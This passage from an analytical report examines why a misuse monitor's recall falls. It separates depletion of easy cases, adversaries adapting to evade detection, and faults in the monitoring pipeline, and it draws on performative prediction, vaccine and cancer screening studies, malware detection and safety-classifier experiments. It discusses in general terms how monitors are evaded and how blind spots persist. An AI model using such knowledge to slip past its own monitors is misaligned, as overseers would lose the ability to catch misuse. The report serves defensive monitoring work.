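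stable: θ minimises the average loss on D(θ), with D(θ) held fixed

optimal: θ minimises PR(θ), with D(θ) changing as θ changes

An invented example shows that the optimal monitor can be unstable. Suppose a platform can choose between a monitor that reads the wording of requests and one that checks payment records, and both raise equally many false alarms. The wording monitor catches 80% of cases as long as people write plainly, but once the platform deploys it, they disguise their wording and it catches only 30%. The payment monitor catches 50% whatever people write, so it is the optimal choice. But it isn't stable, because people write plainly again while it is in use, and the latest data then show that the wording monitor would catch 80%. A platform that always switches to whichever monitor looks better on current data will alternate between them forever, even though the data seem to justify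 every switch.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the population's response is mild enough. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the process converges when that ratio is below one. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly a change in the data alters the gradient of the loss, and γ how sharply the loss rises away from the best model. The condition is unlikely to hold when bad actors rewrite everything as soon as a new monitor appears.

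### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can achieve a low performative risk in two ways. It can predict current data well, which they call learning, or its deployment can shift the data towards a mix on which it makes fewer errors, which they call steering. If φ is the model now in use and θ its replacement, then:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

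Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's average loss on the data that the old model left behind. The bracket is the effect of steering.

Suppose there are 10 bad actors per 1,000 accounts. The old monitor misses 4, and the new one would miss 2 on the same traffic. If launching the new monitor makes half of the bad actors leave, it misses 1, so steering has removed one more miss. If they all stay and find disguises that let half of them through, it misses 5. Its pre-launch test result is the same either way, but after launch it misses either 3 fewer than the old monitor did or 1 more.

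### Outcomes, arrivals and behaviour

The distribution map doesn't specify the mechanism by which deployment changes the data. For monitors, it matters whether deployment changes individuals' outcomes, the mix of people who appear in the data, or how people behave.

Clinical tools usually change the outcome they predict. The sepsis warning described earlier prompts treatment, which prevents the predicted drop in blood pressure. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) isolates this case, in which the prediction changes the outcome but not the patient's recorded features. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American school districts that give extra help to students with a high predicted risk of dropping out. The help can change whether a student graduates but not the student's past grades.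 Misuse monitors mostly change later traffic instead, because a request for malware is already misuse by the time the monitor flags it.

Deployment can also change who uses the system. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) model a population of several groups. Each group's behaviour is fixed, but groups that receive accurate predictions grow, because satisfied users stay and invite others. If the model is never retrained, its overall accuracy can then only rise or stay level, and any improvement comes entirely from the population becoming easier to predict. A misuse monitor has the opposite effect on its targets, because bad actors benefit from its errors. The groups it recognises best shrink fastest, and this selective removal leaves targets that it is worse at recognising, so its recall falls.

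The third possibility is that people change their behaviour. In the standard model, strategic classification, each person weighs the benefit of a favourable decision against the effort of altering the features that the classifier reads. Altering them doesn't change the true label, so a spammer who rewrites a message to pass the filter is still a spammer. Whether people disguise themselves or leave probably depends on their alternatives. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, people facing a monopoly will put as much effort into altering their features as the service is worth to them, and outside options reduce a firm's power to change their behaviour. A bad actor who can get the same help from another AI service has little reason to bother with a disguise, so a service with competitors should see more depletion and less adaptation than one that nobody can replace.

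The table uses invented figures to show how similar the two can look. It starts with 10,000 cases, half plainly worded and half disguised, and leaves out new arrivals. The monitor catches 90% of the plain cases and 30% of the disguised ones, and the platform bans every account the monitor catches.

| | First sweep | Second sweep, if the bans hold | Second sweep, if everyone banned returns in disguise |
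|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cases | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Disguised cases | 5,000 | 3,500 | 9,500 |
| Hits | 6,000 | 1,500 | 3,300 |
| Overall recall | 60% | 37.5% | 33% |
| Missed cases | 4,000 | 2,500 | 6,700 |

Hits and recall fall in both outcomes, and recall ends up at nearly the same level. The hit rate falls further where the bans worked. Only the number of missed cases, which the flags don't show, rises in one outcome and falls in the other.

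### Splitting a fall in the hit rate

The same notation can divide a fall in the hit rate into components. Let H(θ, D) be the hit rate that monitor θ has on traffic D, with 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one. Running the old monitor on the new traffic gives a third figure, H(θ₀, D₁), which splits the total change into two shares:

total change = H(θ₁, D₁) − H(θ₀, D₀)

monitor's share = H(θ₁, D₁) − H(θ₀, D₁)

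environment's share = H(θ₀, D₁) − H(θ₀, D₀)

The two shares add up to the total. If the old monitor finds more than the new one on the same traffic, something in the monitoring system has got worse. The monitor's share can be positive while the hit rate falls, for example, when engineers have improved the monitor but cases have become rarer.

This step takes fairly little work, because reviewers only need to check what the old monitor flags on the new traffic. Restoring the whole old system is harder. If a broken feed has been stripping attachments from messages, both monitors have to be run on the original messages. They would do equally badly on the stripped versions, and the fault would look like a change in the environment. Reviewers are even harder to restore, because nobody can bring back last year's team with the habits it had then.

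The environment's share can have two components: fewer cases, or cases that are harder to find. Let Y = 1 mark a true case and X stand for everything the monitor can see of it. A change in P(Y), the probability that an account is a case, is a change in prevalence. A change in P(X | Y = 1), the mix of features among true cases, affects how many of them the old monitor can catch. Writing π for prevalence and R for recall, so that H = π × R, gives:

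fewer cases = (π₁ − π₀) × R(θ₀, D₀)

harder cases = π₁ × [R(θ₀, D₁) − R(θ₀, D₀)]

These two add up to the environment's share. Unlike the previous step, this one requires estimating prevalence in the new traffic, which means carefully labeling some accounts that neither monitor flagged. A later section works through the full split with numbers.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split changes in performance in similar steps. They also warn that an average can hide a large drop in one group. A hospital model whose accuracy falls from 85% to 83% may have become much worse for some patients and barely changed for the rest. A platform could check for this by calculating the split separately for each language or product.

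The result depends on the order of the steps. In the table above, hits fall by 4,500 when the bans hold. The formulas as written attribute 3,600 of those lost hits to fewer cases and 900 to harder cases. If the recall step comes first, each cause accounts for 2,250. Both calculations are correct. They differ because losing a hard-to-find case removes fewer hits than losing an easy one. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, average over every possible order, a method known as the Shapley value. For the table, that attributes 2,925 lost hits to fewer cases and 1,575 to harder cases. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice, but an operator should still report the range across orders.

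The order also affects the monitor's share, especially after retraining. A monitor retrained on disguised requests may find far more than the old one on the new traffic but no more on last year's.

Zhang and colleagues point out that dividing a change into P(Y) and P(X | Y) assumes that the label produces the features. If the features produce the label, the change should instead be divided into P(X) and P(Y | X). They construct two processes, one for each direction, in which a model's error changes by exactly the same amount, but because of a shift in the label in one and a shift in the features in the other. In general, observational data can't show which direction is right. For misuse monitors, it seems safe to assume that the intention shapes the request. For a sepsis tool, the reverse is more natural, since the measurements precede the outcome.

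New tactics limit what analysts can learn from old labelled data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) notes that analysts can compare two periods only on inputs that occur in both. If nobody used a particular trick last year, analysts can't find out how well the monitor handles it by reweighting last year's labels.

### What the split leaves open

The monitor's share, fewer cases and harder cases do not correspond exactly to degradation, depletion and adaptation, because selective removal also makes the remaining cases harder. In the table, nobody adapts when the bans hold, yet between 900 and 2,250 of the lost hits are attributed to harder cases. Prevalence can also fall for reasons unrelated to the monitor, such as the end of a spam campaign.

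Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add such outside changes to the theory. In their model, the data at time t are a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t

P_t is the part of the data that the deployed model doesn't influence, and α_t is its weight. An operator sees only the mixture. If α_t is one half and overall prevalence falls from 10 to 6 per 1,000, the monitor may have cut prevalence from 10 to 2 in the part that responds to it, or prevalence may have dropped from 10 to 2 in the other part for unrelated reasons, with the remaining part staying at 10 in each case. Both histories produce the same traffic, so no analysis of that traffic can tell them apart without further assumptions.

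*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for software that monitors a data stream for change. Standard detectors can raise an alarm when the stream changes but can't determine whether the model caused the change. The paper's own method determines this by deliberately varying the predictions, which makes it an experiment. A later section covers experimental evidence.

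Even a perfect test for performative effects could not answer the most important question, whether the hit rate fell because of depletion or adaptation, since both are performative effects. Gower-Winter and colleagues define a self-defeating loop as one in which inputs similar to those that received a certain prediction become less common. This happens both when flagged spammers leave and when they rewrite their messages. The test would show that the monitor had affected the spammers, but not whether the platform had less spam or better-hidden spam.

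An operator can use the loss function to distinguish them, but only if it is well chosen and measurable. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) observes that a loss can reward accurate predictions or favourable outcomes, which are different aims. In the table, a loss that counts missed cases falls from 4,000 to 2,500 if the bans hold and rises to 6,700 if people return in disguise. A loss based on the precision of flags could improve because a strict monitor had driven away security researchers who used to set off false alarms.

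### Responses that build up slowly

In the original theory, the population responds fully to a new model, and the same model always leads to the same data. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the theory doesn't specify how long the response takes. Drivers may adjust to a navigation app within hours, while loan applicants may need years to learn how a bank's model works.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add memory by letting the next population depend on the current one as well as on the model. In one of their examples, the data move a fixed fraction δ of the remaining distance in each round:

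new data = (1 − δ) × current data + δ × D(θ)

When δ is 0.2, about half of the change remains after three rounds and about a tenth after ten, even though the operator hasn't changed the monitor since launch.

Prevalence in the screening model follows the same rule. The main difference is that δ in this model depends on the monitor. On the imaginary platform with monthly sweeps, each sweep closes 66% of the gap between current prevalence and its steady level when recall is 60%, but only 41% when recall is 30%.

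Adaptation can be just as gradual. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, several groups hear about changes at different speeds, so some are still responding to a model the institution has already replaced. On a platform, skilled attackers might find a way past a monitor in the first week, and others might copy it over the following months. A slow decline under an unchanged monitor therefore fits both depletion and adaptation.

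Memory also makes it harder to choose a starting point for the split. If a platform replaces its monitor while the population is still responding to the old one, part of the later fall in the hit rate would have happened even without the replacement. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses a more general case in which the data can depend on every model deployed so far. That case would cover people who stay away because of bans issued years ago.

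### The retraining trap

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected after deploying such a model give no reason to change it, even if a much better one exists. The problem is worse for a monitor that learns only from its own catches.

Suppose a monitor catches all 6,000 plain cases on a platform and misses all 4,000 disguised ones. Reviewers see only what it flags, and everything else, including every disguised case, enters the training data as innocent. The model that best fits those data therefore flags no disguised cases, and retraining returns the same monitor. Its recorded recall is 100%, but its true recall is 60%. If the number of disguised cases doubles, recorded recall stays at 100% while true recall drops to 43%. The monitor is stable with respect to its own records, so retraining more often won't help.

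Leaving unflagged accounts out of the training data, instead of recording them as innocent, doesn't reliably solve the problem. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated this approach for lending, where a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. They repeatedly retrained the model on the outcomes of the loans it had approved. In each of three simulations, they introduced a different disturbance at the start, and the model rejected everyone in one group in every later round. The table compares the model's AUROC on the data the system had collected and on an unbiased sample.

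| Initial disturbance | AUROC on collected data | True AUROC | AUROC on collected data without the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data had no good borrowers from the group | 0.811 | 0.660 | 0.795 |
| One-off change in the approval criteria | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.774 |
| Shift in one of the group's features | 0.787 | 0.614 | 0.756 |

Without a disturbance, the true AUROC was 0.756 in all three. The models with a blind spot were clearly worse than the healthy ones, but they looked slightly better on the data available to the lender. The second row is a particular warning for safety teams, because raising a threshold for a single busy month could have the same lasting effect. These simulations use a group of fixed size and show only that the trap is possible. It could be more severe with bad actors, who have a reason to join the group that the monitor overlooks.

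How a company allocates its reviewers can create a similar trap. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a model that sends an officer to one of two areas each day and is more likely to choose the area where more crimes have been found so far. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends the officer only to the second. A company that assigns reviewers to whichever kind of misuse produced the most hits could end up neglecting another kind that is almost as common.

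Reports from the public weaken this loop but don't remove it. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, the first area would get 47.6% of them. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it 46.4% if residents' reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, but only 29% if reports have a twentieth of the total weight. Victims of harassment on a social network can report it, but when a user asks an AI model for help with a weapon, there is usually no witness, so the loop is likely to be stronger for a monitor that looks for such requests.

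Staffing can drift downwards as well. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) studies a system that estimates demand but can't observe demand above the capacity it has set. A simple learner that treats observed demand as the full demand will lower its estimate even if it starts at the correct average. If a company sets its review budget by last quarter's confirmed cases, and the reviewers were too busy to confirm every real case, the next budget will be too small for the same reason.

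Chien and colleagues propose, among other remedies, approving some applicants at random so that the lender collects outcomes it would otherwise never see. Those loans may fail and can leave the borrower worse off. A platform can label a random sample of unflagged accounts without taking action against any of them, though it has to pay reviewers and justify the intrusion on users' privacy.

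## How can one tell that adversaries have changed their behaviour?

Breaking a fall in the hit rate into its components can show that cases have become harder to find, but not why. Bad actors may have adapted, or selective removal may have left only those who were always hard to find. The difference matters to an operator because adaptation may mean that people are learning from enforcement how to avoid it, while selective removal is a by-product of enforcement that works.

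### How recall falls when nobody has changed

Recall can fall by about half even when the monitor stays the same and no one adapts, because bans mostly remove the users who are easiest to catch. Suppose a platform has 1,000 bad actors. Half are careless, and the monitor has a 90% chance of catching each of them in a sweep. The other half are careful, and the chance is 20%. The first sweep catches 450 careless and 100 careful users, so recall is 55%. If the platform bans everyone caught, 50 careless and 400 careful users remain. The second sweep catches 45 careless and 80 careful users, so recall is 28%.

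The size of the drop depends on how much recall varies between actors. If m is average recall before the sweep and v is the variance between actors, then among those who remain:

new recall = m − v ÷ (1 − m)

In the example, m is 0.55 and v is 0.1225, which gives 0.28. *Competing Heterogeneities in Vaccine Effectiveness Estimation* (Nikas, Ahmed and Zarnitsyna, 2023) derives the continuous version for infections, in which the average risk among people not yet infected falls at a rate equal to the variance of their risks.

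A monitor's average recall doesn't limit how far recall can fall when the actors it catches are removed. Recall stays at 55% if every actor has the same 55% chance of being caught at each sweep, but it drops to zero after one sweep if the monitor always catches 55% of the actors and never catches the rest. An operator therefore can't rule out selective removal just because the fall seems too large.

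Tumours can't learn to avoid a test, so cancer screening is a useful check on this reasoning. *Effectiveness, benefit harm and cost effectiveness of colorectal cancer screening in Austria* describes how selective removal could arise there. Some flat growths probably bleed less than others, so a test for blood in the stool may miss them year after year while it finds the rest. *Validity of Fecal Occult Blood Test in the National Cancer Screening Program* found lower recall after the first round in Korea and cites a drop from 85.3% to 69.2% in Israel. But it also cites an Italian study in which recall rose from 57.3% to 84%.

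Measured recall can also fall because of how researchers estimate it. In *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT*, Breekveldt, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues (2022) studied two rounds of the Dutch bowel screening programme. They first calculated recall as the number of cancers found by screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cases, which came to light after a negative test. This figure fell from 84.4% to 73.5%. Interval cases hardly changed, at 9.8 and 9.6 per 10,000 people screened, but cancers found by screening dropped from 52.9 to 26.6 per 10,000 once the first round had cleared the backlog. When Breekveldt and colleagues instead compared interval cases with the number of cancers expected without screening, recall was 76.4% in the first round and 79.1% in the second.

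A platform that divides its own catches by its catches plus users' reports will see the same kind of fall after its first sweep. It should rule out this explanation before investigating whether adversaries have adapted.

### The same problem in vaccine research

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when an influenza vaccine seems to lose its effect during a season. A vaccine can appear to fade even if it halves everyone's risk throughout the season. People at high risk catch influenza early, and more of them do so in the unvaccinated group. That group then has fewer high-risk people left to infect, so its infection rate drops towards the rate among the vaccinated. Epidemiologists call this depletion-of-susceptibles bias.

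In simulations by Nikas and colleagues, a vaccine's effectiveness stayed at 50% but appeared to drop to 17% when people's risks varied widely, and to 38.5% when they varied less. Differences in how well the vaccine works in each person have the opposite effect, because those it protects poorly become infected first. In simulations with realistic values, these differences offset a median of 29% of the apparent waning.

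True waning of vaccine protection corresponds to adaptation, because individuals change, while depletion of susceptibles corresponds to selective removal, because only the mix of people changes. Lipsitch, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) analysed a study design that can separate the two in *Depletion-of-susceptibles bias in influenza vaccine waning studies*. The design excludes unvaccinated people and compares infection rates on the same calendar day between people vaccinated earlier and people vaccinated later. If protection wanes, the earlier group should have the higher rate.

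Lipsitch and colleagues proved that this comparison cannot show false waning if everyone received the vaccine before influenza began to circulate, because neither group had lost members to infection by that point. If protection wanes, the comparison understates the waning, because the group vaccinated earlier has weaker protection and so loses its high-risk members faster. If some people receive the vaccine after influenza begins to circulate, the comparison can show waning when there is none.

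The bias can be small in practice. One study of vaccinated people estimated that effectiveness fell by about 16% for every 28 days since vaccination. When the study included only people vaccinated before the season, the estimate was 18% a month.

*Waning in influenza vaccine effectiveness against influenza A(H1N1)pdm09-associated hospitalization in children* (Chua, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the bias directly for one season in Hong Kong, using blood samples to estimate how many children had unnoticed infections. Uncorrected effectiveness fell from 93.5% two weeks after vaccination to 40.3% at day 270, a loss of 56.9% of its starting value. After correction, the loss was 51.0%, so the bias at day 270 was 5.9 percentage points. At day 120, it was only 1.3 points.

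These figures are uncertain. The interval for effectiveness at day 270 runs from below zero to 83.5%, and the bias would be 16.7 points if a fifth of the unvaccinated children had already been infected when vaccination was offered. The figures also come from a setting with little depletion, where an unvaccinated child's daily risk of infection peaked at 0.08%. By contrast, the monitor in the example removes 55% of bad actors in a single sweep, and the bias accounts for the entire fall in its recall.

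### Comparing accounts by the date of first action

A platform can borrow the vaccine design by comparing accounts according to when it first acted on them. Suppose it warns one group of bad actors in January and a similar group in March, bans nobody until April, and then runs the same monitor on both groups. The monitor will catch the same share of each group if nobody has adapted, but a smaller share of the January group if that group has had time to learn. A software fault can't easily explain the difference, because both groups face the same monitor on the same day.

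The April sweep gives the clearest answer. Suppose learning has halved every January user's chance of being caught, the March users have not yet changed, and both groups have the mix of careless and careful users described above. The sweep catches 27.5% of the January group and 55% of the March group, so it correctly shows that the January rate is half the March rate. If the platform bans everyone it catches and sweeps again in May, it catches 23% of the remaining January users and 28% of the remaining March users. The January rate is now only 16% lower than the March rate, although the remaining January users are as well adapted as before, because removing the users who were caught hides part of the change, as in the vaccine studies.

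Most platforms ban people continuously, which biases the comparison. Accounts warned in January have been through more bans than those warned in March, so the group has lost more of its careless users and looks as if it has adapted. The monitor also creates a bias in the other direction, because it tends to catch careless users first and so they are warned earlier. In the example, 82% of the users caught in the first sweep are careless, compared with 36% of those first caught in the second. If the platform had only warned these users and none had adapted, a later sweep would catch 77% of the first group and 45% of the second. That difference could hide real adaptation in the first group.

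The remedy is to choose at random which of the users caught in the same sweep are warned first. Lipsitch and colleagues propose the same approach for vaccines, with some people vaccinated in early September and others in mid-October. The platform also has to label a sample of the accounts the monitor didn't flag. Otherwise it can't tell whether warned users have stopped or have learned to hide.

### The incentive to change

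Strategic classification, which weighs effort against benefit, predicts who will adapt and by how much. Let a user's score be s, the threshold t, the effort needed to lower the score by one point c, and the value of escaping detection B. A user above the threshold changes if:

c × (s − t) < B

Suppose the threshold is 80 points, lowering a score by one point takes an hour's work, and users will work up to five hours to escape detection. Users who score between 80 and 85 will change just enough to get under 80, and those above 85 won't change. Harsher penalties make users willing to work longer to escape, so more of them will change. The theory also assumes that people know how the classifier will respond, so they probably learn more from a visible block than from a quiet restriction.

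*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) applies this theory to detectors of AI-written text. The detector's operator moves first by publishing a classifier, and the adversary then responds to its fixed boundary. Anyone who can move AI-written text across that boundary will always evade the detector. But a detector can also decline without an adversary, because human writing changes over time. *Hitting a Moving Target* points out that this slower shift may be even harder to deal with, because recent text labelled as human may not be human-written.

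An outsider seldom knows how much each user gains by escaping detection. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) prove that data can only partly determine how willing an agent is to game a model, but are enough to rank agents from most to least willing. Their method estimates each agent's effect on the data as if the agent were a medical treatment, and they tried it on diagnosis coding in the United States. A platform might use the ranking to decide which resellers or large customers to investigate first, but a high rank wouldn't show how much of a fall in recall that reseller or customer caused.

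### Scores just below the threshold

If people change their behaviour just enough to avoid being flagged, their scores should bunch below the threshold and leave a gap above it. An operator can look for this by comparing the current distribution of scores with the one from before launch.

The evidence for adaptation is a rise in the number of cases just below the threshold, ideally one that follows the threshold when the operator moves it. Even then, the operator has to check that its own engineers haven't rescaled the scores. Finding many missed cases just below the threshold is not enough, because borderline scores go with higher risk anyway. In the Dutch bowel screening programme, 1.08% of people whose first test fell just below the threshold had a cancer diagnosed within two years, compared with 0.06% of those with no measurable blood. Banning everyone above the threshold can also look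 like bunching, because it leaves a sharp edge in the distribution of scores.

Successful adaptation may leave no bunching. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a system that watches a classifier's scores for unusual shifts. The system detected a shift in 17 of 20 test settings. In one test, attackers had optimised 22 examples against a particular classifier. That classifier gave them scores of about 0.01, the same as ordinary safe traffic, so watching its scores did not reveal them. A second classifier with a different design gave the same examples an average score of 0.78, against 0.05 for normal traffic, and the system raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

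These examples show why an operator should not expect a monitor's own scores to reveal the people who have evaded it, but there are too few to estimate how often a second classifier would help. Growing disagreement between two classifiers is worth investigating, though unusual but innocent content could also cause it.

### Following the same accounts

The most direct evidence of adaptation is that the same person behaves differently after enforcement. But comparing caught accounts before and after enforcement is misleading, because the monitor caught all of them the first time by definition. In the example, it would catch only 77% of them in the next sweep even if the platform had done nothing, because some of the careful users were caught by chance and will probably escape next time (regression to the mean). A platform therefore needs a comparison group, such as users caught on the same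 day whose warnings it has delayed.

*Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that decides how to respond to Instagram accounts suspected of scraping, the automated copying of data from the site. The system retrains daily on the results of its earlier decisions. In spring 2023, Meta added a new option, a warning that users had to acknowledge before continuing. In a two-week experiment with about 800,000 accounts in each group, adding the warning cut scraping by 15%, and the system chose it 13% of the time. A month later, the system chose it only 4% of the time. Some abusive traffic was resuming almost immediately after the warning appeared, and the researchers concluded that some adversaries had learned to get around it.

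That reading is plausible, but selective removal could explain part of the fall. If the warning drove away the scrapers who took it seriously, those who remained would be the ones who had always ignored it, and the system would choose the warning less often. Evidence that the remaining scrapers had stopped after earlier warnings would show that they had changed their behaviour. Scraping on Instagram still fell by 24% over that month, so even if adaptation weakened the warning, it did not undo the overall gain.

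Timing can help to separate the explanations. Selective removal begins when enforcement begins, so a fall in recall soon afterwards fits both selective removal and adaptation. If behaviour changes after a company announces a new rule but before it starts enforcement, selective removal can't be the reason, because nobody has yet been removed under the rule. The change may still have a cause other than adaptation, because publicity attracts curious newcomers and often coincides with a new product or a new version of the monitor.

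### Old cases, fresh cases and newcomers

An operator can rerun the monitor on labelled cases from before the hit rate fell. If recall holds on the old cases but drops on fresh ones, the monitor still works as it did and the cases have changed. The old cases need to come from a random audit, because if the operator saved only those the monitor caught, recall on them will look almost perfect whatever has happened since. Putting known examples, called seeded cases, through the live system serves a similar purpose.

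Measuring recall separately for newcomers also helps. The table applies four explanations to the example. In the second column, the platform bans everyone it catches. In the third, it only warns them, and the careless users it has warned become careful. In the fourth, newcomers hear about this and are careful from the start. In the last, a fault halves the monitor's recall.

| Recall measured on | At the start | Easy cases removed | Warned users adapt | Newcomers adapt too | Monitor fault |
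|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing bad actors | 55% | 28% | 24% | 24% | 28% |
| Newcomers | 55% | 55% | 55% | 20% | 28% |
| Old audited cases | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 28% |

If the monitor still catches newcomers at the old rate, a general fault is unlikely. But this result doesn't distinguish adaptation among warned users from selective removal, since both leave recall among newcomers at 55%. If recall falls among newcomers but holds on old cases, selective removal alone can't explain the drop. Newcomers may have adapted, particularly if bad actors share what they learn. They may also be a different sort of people, or banned users who have come back under new names.

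### New forms of misuse

A cluster of missed cases in a previously unseen form may come from adversaries who have changed tactics or from new people with different aims. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, deliberately created the second situation by injecting ten attack campaigns into traffic screened by Llama-Guard-3, an openly available safety classifier. Each campaign consisted of one category of harm, such as disinformation or fraud, and nobody in the experiment was responding to the classifier.

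Their detection method uses the classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong under the operator's policy. It raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts become more common than in clean traffic, so it needs no new labels until then. The researchers had left all ten categories out of its training. Each run began with 2,000 clean items, and the campaign's share of traffic then rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The method raised an alarm in all 100 runs, ten per campaign, at a median campaign share of 11.5%. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs on clean traffic. A standard test on the classifier's scores also detected the campaign in all 100 runs, slightly later but with no false alarms.

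In a separate experiment with 100 episodes of drift, Sandoval and Topcu tested whether the detection layer could be repaired after an alarm. They retrained the layer on up to four batches of 300 labelled items and left the classifier unchanged. They counted the layer as repaired if recall and wrongful blocking were within five percentage points of their earlier levels. Retraining met this standard in 79 episodes, 64 of them after the first batch, and in 87 when they could use all the available labels. Recall on held-out items rose in only 44 of the 79, and the median change was 1.4 points.

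The experiment shows that an operator can notice unfamiliar misuse quickly when there is a lot of it. The typical alarm came when about one item in nine belonged to the campaign, a far higher share than most misuse monitors face. Repeated updating also weakened detection. When the researchers ran campaigns one after another and added each to the reference traffic, two of the later ones never triggered an alarm.

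No adversary took part, so the alarms can't be evidence of adaptation, and neither can similar alarms on a live platform. To distinguish new users from existing users who have changed tactics, investigators can check whether the missed cases come from accounts with a record of more obvious misuse.

### A decade of Android malware

There is a long record of malware detectors getting worse over time. For *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, trained detectors on the 2013 apps and tested them on later ones. One detector used features such as the permissions an app requests. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91.6% on apps from 2014, 40.3% on those from 2016 and 2017, and 35.7% on those from 2018 onwards.

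Other findings suggest that this decline had causes other than changes by malware writers. The features of harmless apps moved further from their 2013 pattern than those of malware did, probably because Android and its programming tools had changed. Most of the 20 largest malware families kept fairly stable features, though some families changed a great deal. The detector's AUROC fell from 98.4% to 84.0%, a much smaller drop than in its F1 score. It could still rank malware above harmless apps fairly well, so part of the loss may come from a threshold that no longer suited the traffic.

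New labels helped, and with 400 newly labelled apps a month, the better of two updating methods reached an F1 score of 70.5% on apps from 2018 onwards. The improvement doesn't identify the cause either, since new labels should help whether malware writers, harmless apps or the mix of malware families had changed.

The data could also hide the most successful adaptation. Kamol and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no antivirus product that scanned it raised an alarm, and as malware if at least four did. Malware altered to evade all of them would be recorded as harmless, and its new features would count as change among harmless apps.

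## How can one tell that the monitor itself is failing?

A frozen model always gives the same input the same score. If its recall falls while the people it screens behave as before, something around the model has changed. This could be the data that reach it, the threshold, the rules or the people who review its flags. Operators control most of these, so they can test for a failing monitor more directly than for adapting adversaries or a shrinking target population.

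### Faults and the traces they leave

Each kind of fault lowers recall in a different part of the traffic and leaves its own traces.

| What changed | Where recall falls | What else the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| An input is missing or has a new format | In every kind of case that depends on the input | More empty or unreadable fields; scores shift for innocent accounts too |
| Some traffic bypasses the monitor | On the bypassed route only | The monitor receives fewer items than the service handles |
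| Somebody raised the threshold | In cases that score between the old threshold and the new one | Scores look the same as before, but flags and false alarms both drop |
| A new AI model replaced the one under watch | In conversations with the new model | Scores shift on the day of the release |
| The service added a language or product | In the new language or product only | Recall holds everywhere else |
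| The policy now defines misuse more narrowly | In the redefined category | Flags hold steady, but reviewers reject more of them |
| Reviewers are tired or have had new training | After the flag, at the review stage | Flags hold steady; confirmations vary by reviewer and by shift |

Operators can easily overlook traffic that bypasses the monitor. This can happen when law or technology changes, as when a legal exemption lapsed in Europe or when services adopted end-to-end encryption. Suppose a monitor finds 6,000 cases among 1,000,000 accounts, and 300,000 of those accounts then move to an app that it can't read. If misuse is equally common on both apps, the monitor will now find 4,200 cases. The hit rate will fall from 6.0 to 4.2 per 1,000 if the operator still counts all the accounts as screened, but will stay at 6.0 if the operator counts only the remaining 700,000.

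In cervical screening, gaps in coverage account for more missed disease than wrong results do. *Cervical screening* (Kyrgiou, Arbyn and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of new cervical cancers in which 60% of the women had not kept to the screening schedule and another 30% had attended but received a false negative result.

A narrower definition of misuse changes what the operator counts without changing what the monitor can detect. To measure the effect, the operator can ask reviewers to label the same past items under both the old and new definitions.

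### A step on a known date

The best sign of a fault is a sudden drop in recall on the day of a known change, across all kinds of misuse and accounts of every age. Spammers and fraudsters rarely change their methods on the same day, and selective removal can't affect accounts that the monitor is screening for the first time. Those accounts also show the drop most clearly, because the hit rate among older accounts partly rebounds after a loss of recall.

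Operators should date each hit by when the monitor screened the item. If they use the date a reviewer confirmed the hit, a two-week review queue will make a sudden drop look gradual.

A hit rate that drops when a new version of the monitor is released may have another cause, because operators often release a new version together with a new policy, and bad actors may respond to the announcement. A staged release gives better evidence. The operator can give the new version to a random half of accounts a week early and compare the two halves on the same days.

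The rate at which a monitor flags innocent traffic can also reveal a fault. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested one version of Google's system for reading mammograms. It flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same manufacturer. The two groups of women may have differed, but the gap is large, and more than 98% of the women in the study did not have cancer.

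The researchers then ran the system silently at two London screening services in 2023, with thresholds based on 2016 data. In about the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The system still ranked images as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods, but the old thresholds no longer suited the new images. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds, the system flagged 6.7% and 10%.

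In London, the shift produced too many flags. A shift in the other direction would have led to missed cancers, and detecting it from cancer cases would have taken far longer because there were only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women. Kelly and colleagues found that results varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect. Flags are more common than cases, so a change in the flag rate is usually the earlier warning.

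Testing before launch may not reveal such problems. According to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, most studies evaluate an algorithm at one site, on one device from one manufacturer.

### Decline without a step

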